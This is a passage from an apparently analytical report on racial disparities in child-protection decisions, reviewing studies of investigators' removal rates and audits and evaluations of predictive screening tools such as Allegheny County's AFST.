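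*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) used this rotation to study more than 240,000 investigations of school-age children. The average removal rate was 3%. Investigators' removal rates ranged from 2.1 percentage points below the local average at the 10th percentile to 2.4 points above it at the 90th.

Some of that spread is due to chance. An investigator with the average caseload of 315 and a true removal rate of 3% would have an observed rate more than 1.2 percentage points above or below it about one time in five. A better measure is how well an investigator's record on other cases predicts the next child's outcome. When that record was 2.4 points stricter, the next child was about one point more likely to enter foster care. That is a large difference to depend on which investigator was next in rotation, since only 2% of the investigations in the sample ended in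 placement.

Investigators also differ in skill. In *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024) found that some Michigan investigators both removed fewer safe children and missed fewer endangered ones. Differences in strictness alone can't explain this, because a more lenient investigator would remove fewer safe children but miss more endangered ones. Investigators who were one standard deviation better than their office's average on a combined score for both errors had 1.6 points fewer needless removals and 1.1 points fewer missed cases. A tool that pulled everyone toward the average would make these investigators' decisions worse.

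Hotline screeners vary too, including in how differently they treat Black and white children. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that this variation fell after Allegheny County introduced the AFST.

### How to measure bias when outcomes are hidden

To measure an unwarranted disparity, researchers must compare children who would face the same danger at home, but they can't observe what would have happened at home to a child the agency removed. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) use the Michigan rotation to address this problem in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*. The state's hotline also assigns calls almost at random, because each call goes to the screener who has waited longest.

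Let Y* = 1 if a child would be the subject of a new investigation within six months if left at home, and Y* = 0 if not. This is the study's stand-in for the potential for future maltreatment. For the screeners, the method works as follows:

1. For each screener, and separately for Black and white children, calculate the share of calls that ended in foster care. Then calculate how many of the children who stayed at home had a new investigation within six months.
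2. Plot the second number against the first and extend the line to a placement rate of zero. If no call to a screener led to placement, every child stayed at home and no outcome is hidden. Because calls arrive almost at random, those children would also represent all the others. Many screeners are already close to zero, so the line doesn't have to extend far. It gives an average risk, μ, of 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children.
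3. Use μ to work out how often screeners sent in the calls about children with Y* = 1. For each race, with S = 1 for a call that the screener sent in:

   P(S = 1 | Y* = 1) = 1 − P(S = 0 and Y* = 1) / μ

   The top of the fraction is observable because children whose calls were screened out stayed at home. If 43 of every 1,000 calls about Black children were screened out and followed by a new investigation, for example, screeners would have sent in 86 of the 129 calls about children with Y* = 1, or two thirds. A matching formula covers children with Y* = 0.
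4. Subtract the white rate from the Black rate for each type of child. Call the differences Δ₁ and Δ₀, and average them using the overall risk μ̄:

   Δ = (1 − μ̄)Δ₀ + μ̄Δ₁

Baron and colleagues applied the same steps to investigators and the cases they received to calculate the gap in removals. They combined the two stages to calculate the gap in placement for all calls. They used about 207,000 calls and 245,000 investigations.

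| Decision | Unwarranted Black–white gap | Average rate | Gap as a share of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in a call | 5.0 points | 60% | 8% |
| Removing a child after screening in | 1.7 points | 3.4% | 50% |
| Placement, out of all calls | 1.1 points | 2.0% | 55% |

Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Most of the gap was among children who had that potential. In that group, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered care. Among the other children, the gap was about half a percentage point and not statistically significant.

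Baron and colleagues suggest that white children in danger may be "under-placed", but that interpretation depends on whether foster care helps. Gross and Baron found that, among Michigan children whom some investigators would remove and others would not, removal cut the chance of a later maltreatment investigation by 13 percentage points and improved school attendance. Joseph Doyle's earlier research in Illinois used the same design and found that foster care lowered earnings and increased crime. In a system like the one Doyle studied, the same racial gap in placement would mean that removal harmed Black children more.

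The gap also depended on the investigator's race. Among children with maltreatment potential, white investigators removed Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than white children, while Black investigators removed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. Most Michigan investigators are white, so the average gap mostly reflects their decisions.

The main weakness is the outcome measure, since a new investigation depends on someone calling the hotline. If people report Black families too readily, some of the Black children with Y* = 1 are not in danger, and the true gap is probably larger than the estimate. Y* also doesn't measure severity, so one child with Y* = 1 may be in much more danger than another, and an investigator in the home may be able to see that. Baron and colleagues found similar results when they used confirmed maltreatment or later placement, which is reassuring,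 although agency decisions affect those outcomes too.

Investigators might also change a family's risk without removing the child, for example by referring the parents to services. The gap could be zero if contact with investigators lowered Black children's risk by about five points and raised white children's by about as much, which seems unlikely. But in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues estimate that investigators' errors in recording children's race hide around 24% of the unwarranted gap in placement decisions.

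### How much of the gap a screening tool can reach

For each type of child, the placement gap splits into a screeners' part and an investigators' part:

placement gap = (screening gap × removal rate after screening in) + (removal gap × screening-in rate)

Screeners account for 13% to 19% of the placement gap between Black and white children, and investigators account for the rest. Multiplying the gap in screening-in rates by white children's removal rate, and the gap in removal rates by Black children's screening-in rate, gives the 13% figure. Using Black children's removal rate and white children's screening-in rate instead gives 19%. The screeners' share is small because investigators remove only 3.4% of the children they investigate, so most of the extra investigations of Black children end without a removal.

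If a hotline tool eliminated the whole unwarranted gap in Michigan's screening decisions and investigators carried on as before, the placement gap would fall only from 55% to between 45% and 48%. Families would still benefit, because an investigation is a burden even when the child stays at home.

The screeners' share of the gap could be larger elsewhere. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that Allegheny's unwarranted screening gap before the AFST was 8.8 to 10.5 points, about twice Michigan's, although they used placement within six months as the outcome. Screening also matters more in a county that removes more of the children it investigates. A tool for investigators could address the larger part of the gap, but it would leave the screeners' part in place if it only equalised decisions among children already under investigation.

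### The gap across the country

*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, a later study by Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), applies the same definition to 23 million investigations in 45 states. The federal data don't identify investigators, so the study can't use rotation. Instead it sets limits on how many of the children placed in foster care would have been re-investigated had they stayed at home. The lower limit is the rate among children who did stay at home, and the upper limit is 100%. If an agency places 5% of children and re-investigates 15% of the rest, the true risk across all the children is between 15% and just over 19%.

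Across all combinations of these limits for Black and white children, the unwarranted gap ranged from 0.17 to 1.66 points. The study's main estimate is 1.22 points, or 21% of the white placement rate. That estimate depends on treating every combination as equally plausible, so the range, which is entirely above zero, is the more reliable result. These gaps are measured after an investigation has begun, so the relevant comparison is Michigan's 1.7 points, not its 55%.

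The gap was positive in 37 of the states with full data and negative in eight, including Florida and Alabama. It was larger where Black people made up a smaller share of the population. In a later version of the paper, Baron and colleagues report that the racial makeup of a state's caseworkers also helps predict the gap, which fits the Michigan results.

Between 2008 and 2020, the national gap between the placement rates of investigated Black and white children fell from 1.9 percentage points to 0.76. The Black rate fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, while the white rate hardly changed. A county that adopted a risk score in those years might have seen its gap narrow anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate the score's effect.

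### Need and bias as explanations

These estimates begin with a hotline call or an investigation, so they leave out the gap in who gets reported. Klinman and Graham attribute 80–90% of Washington's racial disparities in placement to disparities in the reports the agency receives. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, conclude that Black children are over-represented in most foster care systems mainly because agencies investigate them more often, and that investigators then remove Black and white children at similar rates.

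That last finding is compatible with the 50% gap in Michigan removals because the two comparisons differ. Before any adjustment for risk, investigators nationally removed 6.9% of the Black children and 5.8% of the white children they investigated, a much smaller difference than the twofold gap in the population. But among the children who stayed at home, the white children were more likely to be re-investigated. Investigators can therefore remove Black and white children at similar rates and still treat children at equal risk differently.

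Brett Drake and his colleagues, whose national comparison found lower adjusted odds of removal for Black children by 2017, argue that the racial gaps mostly reflect need. Black children are more likely to grow up poor, and poor children are more likely to be maltreated, so even an unbiased system would receive more reports about Black children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Drake's group found in 2011 that racial gaps in confirmed maltreatment were broadly similar to those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Caseworkers don't decide those outcomes, so the comparison is a useful check for bias. It is an indirect check, though, because two gaps can be the same size for different reasons.

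The argument is stronger if poverty causes maltreatment, rather than only being more common in families that have other problems. Researchers have tested this by studying income changes caused by factors outside the family, such as tax credits, minimum wage rises, child support payments and unconditional cash transfers. Rittenhouse and colleagues read these studies as evidence that the link is causal. They also cite research in which racial gaps in referrals, confirmed maltreatment and placement shrank or reversed after researchers adjusted for income.

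One objection to adjusting for income is that it can hide some of the unequal treatment being measured. If agencies watch poor families more closely and remove their children more readily, some of the unequal treatment of Black families happens because they are poor, and comparing only equally poor families leaves that part out. In their national study, Baron and colleagues call this "included variable bias." There is also evidence of bias in reporting from several studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and to miss it if the child was white.

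A second reply is that need can't easily explain the racial gap in removals after a report in Michigan. Reported white children there were slightly more likely to be re-investigated than reported Black children, yet Black children entered care more often. (The bias-reversal argument also predicts lower measured risk among reported Black children if callers report Black families on weaker grounds.) Adjusting for features such as the child's age, the family's size and the type of allegation reduced the removal gap only from 1.7 points to 1.6. Baron and colleagues also fitted a model of investigators' decisions, which suggested that racial preferences or mistaken beliefs were the main cause, though that conclusion relies on more assumptions than the estimate of the gap.

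Higher need plausibly explains a good part of why people report Black children at higher rates, but it is a poor explanation for why investigators remove Black children more often than white children with the same measured risk. Bias probably contributes to that difference in removals.

The role of class in the second gap is less clear. Baron and colleagues define unwarranted disparity to include unequal treatment that occurs because Black families are more often poor, so the 55% doesn't measure racial prejudice alone. They don't estimate a separate gap between poor and better-off children.

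### Questionnaires as a check on judgement

Agencies were trying to make caseworkers more consistent long before they had predictive risk models. Some adopted actuarial instruments such as Structured Decision Making, which add up points for facts linked to later maltreatment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites a 2000 study by Baird and Wagner in support of the long-standing claim that these instruments predict better than clinical judgement. But better prediction in a test doesn't guarantee better or fairer decisions in an agency, where the score depends on the answers workers enter.

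Investigators in Michigan complete a 22-question risk form, and some items require a judgement about the parent, such as whether the main caretaker "views incident less seriously than the department". Gross and Baron cite fieldwork by Emily Bosk, who found that investigators often changed their answers until the score matched what they already believed. Investigators can also adjust the risk level at their discretion.

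The differences between Michigan investigators described above, and the 50% gap in removals, therefore arose in an agency that already had a standard form. The form did not make investigators consistent or remove the racial gap. It may still have helped, but nobody compared these investigators with a similar group who didn't use one.

Washington's forms also show racial gaps. In 2016 data, caseworkers recorded at least one safety threat for 22% of Native American families, 13% of white families and 12% of Black families. When they found a threat, they judged whether a safety plan could control it while the child stayed at home. They recorded a concern at this second step for 72% of the Black families who reached it, more than for any other group. On the state's Structured Decision Making form, they recorded a recent drug problem for 23% of Native American caregivers and 13% of white caregivers.

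Klinman and Graham could not tell whether these differences came from the forms, the workers or the families' circumstances. The answers on substance use matched those on the safety form, but caseworkers filled in both, so the same mistake could appear in both. In a 2020 evaluation of the North Carolina Family Assessment Tool, Klinman found that the Structured Decision Making items on substance use were little better than chance at predicting placement within a year.

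## What audits of the scores themselves have found

To audit a risk score, auditors compare the scores with what later happened to the children. They don't examine how workers used the scores, so an audit can only help to show whether the score is biased. The result depends heavily on which outcome the auditors choose. Most have used removal, which is what most of these tools predict. Removal depends on the agency's own decisions, so these audits can miss bias in those decisions. A few have used hospital visits or deaths, which depend less on the agency.

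### The AFST checked against removals

In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) audited the first version of the AFST, which several of them had built. They used 46,503 records, one for each child in each referral that the county screened in from April 2010 to July 2014. They fitted the model on 32,086 of these and tested it on the other 14,417.

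The audit tested a rebuilt copy of the tool because the original accuracy test had two mistakes. Some siblings from the same referral appeared in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, and the developers had chosen the model's features using all the data, including the test data. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The developers had reported about 0.77, and the copy got 0.74. With the cut-off set at the highest-scoring 25%, the copy flagged 54% of the children who entered care within two years and 20% of those who didn't.

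The copy was poorly calibrated by race at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children entered care. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with an 18. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the model overestimated the risk for high-scoring white children compared with Black children who had the same scores, the opposite of what many critics would expect.

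That conclusion holds for the risk of removal but may not hold for danger. If Allegheny's investigators removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, as Michigan's did, a larger share of Black than white children who scored 20 would enter care, even if the score measured danger equally well for both groups. The developers said they might recalibrate the scores within each racial group. That would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's at the top of the scale, and could build any bias in the investigators' decisions into the tool.

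The false positive rate at the 25% cut-off was also significantly higher for mixed-race children. The developers thought this could lead people to see mixed-race families as over-investigated. Some imbalance is unavoidable when a calibrated score is used on groups with different removal rates. A false positive here is a child who was flagged but did not enter care, and the investigation may still have been justified.

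The evidence on class is a footnote in which Chouldechova and colleagues say they ran similar checks by poverty status and found "no strong indication of predictive bias". They give no figures. Also, if the agency removes poor children more readily, a check against removals would not detect it.

The second version gave similar results. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, report an AUC of 0.744 for Black children and 0.774 for other children. Black children flagged as high-risk were 3.10 times as likely to enter care as unflagged Black children. Among other children, the ratio was 3.20. The developers take this as a sign that the model was not miscalibrated, but similar ratios can hide different levels of risk. If 48% of flagged and 15% of unflagged Black children entered care, and 32% and 10% of other children did, the ratio would be 3.2 in both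 groups, even though flagged Black children would be 1.5 times as likely to enter care as other flagged children. The developers acknowledge that other children still seemed to score slightly too high compared with Black children.

### What leaving race out changed

Before the first version went live, the developers compared a model that used race with one that didn't. Including race hardly improved accuracy, raising the AUC from about 0.76 to 0.77. Both models put 49% of the cases in which a child had died or nearly died from maltreatment into the top group, which the county would screen in by default. Many of those incidents happened before or at the same time as the referral, so this was a weak test of prediction.

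Removing race from the model changed the racial makeup of the risk groups more. Black children made up 37.1% of the sample. Their share of the highest-risk group fell from 56.3% to 51.4%, and their share of the lowest-risk group rose from 15.0% to 19.3%. The developers recommended leaving race out, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services adopted that version.

These shares can be turned into flagging rates. The top group contained 24% of the sample, so the chance that the race-free model flags a Black child is

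P(flag | Black) = P(Black | flag) × P(flag) / P(Black) = 0.514 × 0.24 / 0.371 ≈ 33%

The model without race flags about 19% of other children. If the model with race flagged the same number of children, the rates would be about 36% and 17%. Leaving race out therefore reduced the gap from roughly 20 percentage points to 15. The developers expected some gap to remain, because features such as criminal justice history are closely correlated with race.

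*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a summary by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, lists race among the factors used to calculate the AFST's scores, but the county's documents contradict this.

### How a child's estimate becomes a household's label

The ACLU and HRDAG did the main outside audit of the AFST. They had the county's data on referrals from 2010 to 2014, the weights for several versions of the tool, and three months of scores from early 2021. They mostly analysed an updated form of the second version, which was in use in July 2021. The ACLU argues that many of the developers' technical choices were really policy choices.

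One such choice was which features to keep. For the first version, the developers started with more than 800 and dropped those with a t-ratio below 1.6. A t-ratio is a feature's estimated weight divided by its standard error, so a low one means the weight could easily be due to chance. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and applied a stricter cut-off of 2.2, which left 71 features in the placement model. They described both cut-offs as "rather arbitrary". For the second version, they used LASSO, a method that sets the weights of less useful features to zero, and it kept 126 of 451 features.

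The developers also divided the estimates into 20 bands, each containing 5% of the children's records. The bands don't cover equal ranges of risk, so two children with a score of 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child with a 6 and a child with a 10. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, write that the choice of 20 bands "was not a principled decision".

The choice with the clearest effect on racial gaps was to give each household its highest-scoring child's score. Suppose the hungry seven-year-old from the earlier example scores 6 but has a 15-year-old brother who scores 18. The teacher said nothing about the brother, but his score puts the referral under the high-risk protocol. The county had a reason to score him, because its policy already required workers to assess every child in a referral. But it could have shown the screener both scores, or only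 the score of the child the teacher called about.

Taking the maximum score among a household's children raises scores in large households. By design, about 15% of individual records score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 15% for one child, 39% for three and 56% for five. Siblings share much of their family's history, so the real increase is smaller.

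The ACLU found that similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each individual score, except at 1 and 20. With household labels, the tool would have put 33% of Black households and 20% of other households under the high-risk protocol. Like the county, the ACLU counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone in the referral as Black. Larger households are more likely to meet that definition, but size did not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size. Among referrals that named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others.

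Scores from the tool's use in practice show the same pattern. The first version flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for "mandatory" investigation between August 2016 and May 2018, according to the digital rights group EFF, which cites an Associated Press report on research at Carnegie Mellon University. It flagged Black children about 1.6 times as often, but that doesn't show whether the ratio is larger or smaller than the difference in the danger the children faced.

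The developers also tested the tool differently from how the county used it. They mostly compared each child's own score with that child's outcome. When the ACLU used household scores or labels instead, some results showed lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time it published the audit.

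### Jail, benefits and behavioral health records

Some of the AFST's features record whether a person has ever appeared in a county system. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail permanently counts as having a jail record, even if the case ended without a conviction. In the county's data, 65% of Black households and 40% of other households had a jail record. The figures for juvenile probation were 27% and 9%.

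The ACLU refitted the model without some of these records. Removing the juvenile probation data lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing all the "ever" features lowered it by the same amount and narrowed the racial gap among referrals that named five or more people from 17.4 points to 15.6. These features added almost nothing to overall accuracy, which is a good argument for dropping them. But most of the racial gap remained, presumably because the other features carry much of the same information.

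The racial difference is smaller in public benefits records, where 97% of Black households and 80% of others have at least one record of eligibility. Because nearly every referred family has such a record, it can't do much to distinguish one from another. It may do more to distinguish poor families from better-off ones, but the audit doesn't give flagging rates by income.

The second version dropped benefits data. Vaithianathan and colleagues attribute this to changes in the records, which no longer matched the data used to build the tool, rather than to concern about class. That version still used other features related to class, including the local poverty rate, the mother's education, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had paid for the child's birth.

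Using behavioral health records could discriminate against people with disabilities. The version of the model that the ACLU analysed used three features from these records, including whether an alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioral health services. The auditors found pairs of people who differed only on that feature, and the person who had used the services scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points can be enough to move a family from the range where the screener has full discretion to the high-risk protocol. Refitting the model without any behavioral health data again barely changed its accuracy.

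The paired comparison shows directly that using public treatment can raise a family's score. It doesn't show how many families crossed the high-risk cut-off for this reason, or whether parents with disabilities were flagged more often than other parents whose children faced the same danger.

### Scores and hospital injuries

To see whether the scores reflect more than the agency's own reactions to families, the developers linked the county's referrals with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If the scores reflect real danger, high-scoring children should have more injuries.

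Children with higher scores were more likely to have hospital visits for injuries. For the first version of the model, 3.14% of children with a score of 20 had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of children with a score of 1. For accidental falls, where less of a difference would be expected, the rates were 5.25% and 3.79%. *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), an announcement of a later study by AUT, the developers' university, reports that high-scoring children were nine times as likely as low-scoring ones to have a hospital visit for an abusive injury. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100 children, so most high-scoring children had no such visit.

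The results by race come from the validation of the second version. The table gives odds ratios for a hospital visit after a referral, comparing children in high-risk referrals with all other referred children. A ratio of 1 would mean that the high-risk flag was unrelated to that kind of visit. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Reason for hospital visit | Non-Black children | Black children |
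|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) |
| Abusive injury | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) |
| Cancer | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |

The flag was related to injury in both groups, so the model predicts more than the agency's own decisions. The relationship was weaker for Black children, possibly because the agency's past decisions about Black families had less to do with danger, which would make a model trained on those decisions worse at predicting danger for them.

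Odds ratios can't show that the tool overstates the danger to Black children. Suppose 9% of flagged children in both groups later had an injury. With the ratios in the table, about 6.6% of unflagged Black children and 5.0% of unflagged non-Black children would also have had one. A flag would then mean the same danger for both groups, and the tool's main racial fault would be that it missed more of the danger to Black children. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need the injury rate at each score for each group.

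The cancer row is a placebo test. Abuse doesn't cause cancer, so a link between the score and cancer would suggest that high-scoring children visit this hospital more or differ from other children in ways unrelated to abuse. The link was not significant for Black children or for all children together. But for non-Black children the ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury. The interval is wide, so this result may be due to chance. If it isn't, part of the stronger link between scores and injuries among non-Black children may have nothing to do with maltreatment.

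The hospital study's injury data are good evidence that high-scoring children are in more danger on average, but they don't show that Black and white children with the same score are in equal danger. They also leave out most neglect, which rarely puts a child in hospital. Doctors decide which injuries to record as abusive, and racial bias can affect that judgement. AUT therefore goes too far in presenting the study as "settling a longstanding debate" about using removal as a proxy for harm. AUT also says that the tool's greater sensitivity to white children's risk means agencies may be under-protecting them.

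### Tools in Colorado, Los Angeles and New York

Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues built a similar tool for Douglas County, Colorado, using 221,519 records of referred children in the Denver area and Larimer County, and left out 41 features related to race (*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, 2019). In the test data, Black and Hispanic children entered care at about the same rate as other children with the same score, so the calibration problem in the first AFST isn't inevitable.

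The Colorado developers also checked the scores against later deaths and near-deaths. Children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as lower-scoring children to die or nearly die. The ratio was 5.63 for Hispanic children but 1.40 for Black children. The figure for Black children is very uncertain, because only 53 Black children in the data had any severe, near-fatal or fatal incident. But it resembles the pattern in Pittsburgh's hospital data, and it suggests that a score can be well calibrated for removals in every group and still be a much weaker predictor of serious harm in one of them.

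In Los Angeles County, the model flags the riskiest 10% of referrals for extra attention. It was well calibrated by race but had unequal error rates. The last two rows of the table below follow from the first three if the removal rates apply to the same referrals.

| Los Angeles County | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate | 22% | 16% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 5.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
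| False negative rate | 50.4% | 58.4% | 54.9% |
| Share flagged | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Share of flags followed by removal | 72% | 73% | 75% |

Among children who would not enter care, Black children were about twice as likely as white children to be flagged, even though a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. Whether this is unfair depends on why the removal rates differ, which the audit can't determine. It also depends on what happens after a flag, since a mistaken flag does less harm if it brings a family extra help than if it brings extra suspicion. Los Angeles County said in 2024 that its pilot had not increased racial bias, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

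The Markup's investigation focuses on a model that New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used since 2018 to choose which open investigations get an extra review. Reporters obtained the agency's internal audit, which described a model with 279 variables based on cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables included the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. The model didn't use race, but the audit said some variables "may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)". It also said the training data probably contained "implicit and systemic biases", because the agency investigates some families at disproportionate rates.

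The internal audit still found that the model was better than the agency's earlier rules for choosing cases, such as whether the child was under one year old or a caretaker had misused drugs. The model more accurately predicted which past cases had ended in harm. But the audit also found that most of the model's flags would probably be wrong, because severe harm is so rare.

ACS has since retrained the model. According to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model now uses investigations from 2012 to 2022 and only the agency's own records. It predicts whether investigators will confirm physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The agency scores each investigation on its tenth day, using the highest estimate for any child involved, and reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year. Neither the reviewers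 nor the investigators see the score.

The New York target has some advantages over removal because it leaves out neglect, which is harder to separate from poverty, and doesn't depend on a judge's decision to place a child. It still depends on someone reporting the family and an investigator confirming the abuse, and people in New York report Black families at seven times the rate for white families. ACS told The Markup that its audits examine whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups. Outsiders can't check this because the city's 2026 entry for the tool contains no results by race.

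### Why an unequal score doesn't settle the question

The clearest finding from Allegheny is that the tool flags Black families more often than others. That alone doesn't show that the racial gap in the county's investigations has grown since it adopted the tool. Screeners already investigated Black families at a higher rate before they had the score, and once they had it, their decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's recommendations alone would have been.

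*A Data-Driven Simulation of the New York State Foster Care System* (2022) modelled the introduction of a similar tool across the state and concluded that it would not necessarily improve racial equity or reduce the number of children in care. This result depends on assumptions about how the system would respond. Allegheny's records from before and after August 2016 allow a more direct comparison of the decisions its workers made.

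## Allegheny County before and after its screening tool

Allegheny County's screeners began using AFST scores in August 2016, and the county has records from several years before and after. Two teams have used these records to study whether the tool changed the county's racial gaps. One worked under contract to the county, and the other includes two of the people who built the tool. Both found that some gaps between Black and white children narrowed. But the gap in investigations seems to have been closing before the tool was in use, so it is hard to know how much of the change the tool caused.

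### The county's commissioned evaluation

In early 2016, after a competition, the county chose a team at Stanford University to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred for neglect between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It left out the four months in between because the software at first produced a score only if a child in the referral was already in the county's records. That rule left many babies without a score even though their parents had long histories with the county.

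The evaluators counted a decision to screen a child in as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating, such as opening a case, or if someone referred the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen a child out as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months.

After adjustment for changes in the families referred, the share of accurate screen-ins rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, an increase of 2.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.8). The whole gain was among white children, whose rate rose from 43.0% to 49.5%. The rate for Black children stayed at about 45.5%. Screeners accurately screened in about 24 more children a month, almost all of them white. The accuracy of screen-outs fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The fall was largest among children aged four to six, for whom the county had just stopped requiring field screens.

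To see whether the gains lasted, the evaluators fitted trend lines to the monthly rates. Leaving out a separate term for a change in state law at the end of 2014, the model is

rate in month t = a + b·t + c·(1 if after the tool, otherwise 0) + d·(months since the tool)

where b is the earlier trend, c is the jump when the tool came into use and d is the change in trend afterwards. The accuracy of screen-ins jumped by 10.2 points and then slipped by about half a point a month. For Black children it jumped by 8.1 points and then fell by 0.6 points a month, fast enough to cancel the jump in about 14 months. For white children the jump was 10.0 points and the monthly loss only 0.25. Accuracy had been slipping slightly before the tool too, and the change in trend was not statistically significant, so some of this fading may be an older decline continuing.

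Screeners sent 48.2% of referred children for investigation before the tool was introduced and 46.2% after. The rate had been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month, but it stopped falling once the tool was in use.

The evaluators found no sign that screeners became more consistent with one another, but only 11 screeners had handled at least 350 referrals in both periods, so the analysis was likely to detect only a very large change. Before the tool, both these 11 and their colleagues screened in 48% of children. Afterwards, the 11 screened in 53% and everyone else screened in 36%. This gap is worrying because the tool was meant to make screeners more consistent. It doesn't prove that the office became less consistent, though, because the two groups may have been taking different kinds of calls.

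Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists smaller racial disparities in case openings among the key findings. The county highlighted the outcome on which the racial gap changed most. The evaluators, however, concluded that there were "no large or consistent differences" between racial or age groups across the outcomes they studied.

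### The racial gap in investigations

The larger study, which Rittenhouse and colleagues published in July 2026, covers 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. It stops there so that the pandemic doesn't affect the results. Rittenhouse and colleagues call a referral Black if it names at least one Black child, and white if it names a white child and no Black child. They estimate the tool's effect on the gap between the two as

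(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Without any adjustment, the share of Black referrals that screeners sent for investigation fell by 4.0 percentage points and the share of white referrals fell by 0.7, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both groups equally, including any such effect of the tool itself, so this method can't show whether the tool raised or lowered investigations overall.

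The table gives the main results in percentage points. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Black–white gap before | Fall in the gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in, unadjusted | 10.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 to 4.8 |
| Screened in, adjusted for score and type of referral | 6.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| Removed within three months, neglect referrals only | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
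| Removed within three months, compared with abuse referrals | 3.5 | 1.7 | −0.1 to 3.5 |

The second row compares referrals with the same risk score, the same kinds of allegation and reporter, and children of similar ages. That comparison alone shrinks the original gap by about 40%. The tool is associated with a further reduction of nearly half of the remaining gap.

Most of the narrowing was among referrals that score 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. This is where a real effect should appear, because the high-risk protocol applies to these families whatever their race. (The match is not exact. Rittenhouse and colleagues rescored old referrals with the tool's third version, so some of the referrals in this group didn't have a high score on the screener's screen at the time.)

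The unwarranted disparity in screening also fell after the county adopted the tool, from between 8.8 and 10.5 points to between 6.2 and 7.2, which left about 70% of it in place.

Racial gaps in screening decisions also varied less from one screener to another after the tool was introduced. For each of 29 screeners, Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white referrals that the screener sent for investigation. The variance of these differences was 4.7 times as large before the tool as after it. This seems to contradict the 2019 evaluation, but the newer study included anyone with at least 20 referrals in each period. If a screener took ten Black and ten white referrals and sent half of each for investigation on average, chance alone would often produce a gap of 20 points in either direction. A few screeners who joined shortly before August 2016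 could therefore make the earlier variation look large. The 2019 evaluation reduced this noise by including only screeners with at least 350 referrals, but that left too few of them, so neither result settles whether the tool made screeners more consistent.

### Was the gap already closing?

The method works only if the Black and white rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. To check this, Rittenhouse and colleagues ran event studies, which compare the gap in each period with the gap in a baseline period. In the yearly version, with 2015 as the baseline, the screening gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly came back, although the drop lasted among the highest-scoring referrals.

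However, 2016 includes seven months without the tool. The quarterly version separates those months but is noisy, and its baseline, April to June 2016, had an unusually small gap. Compared with that quarter, the gaps after August 2016 don't look smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but say they see no consistent trend in the years before the tool.

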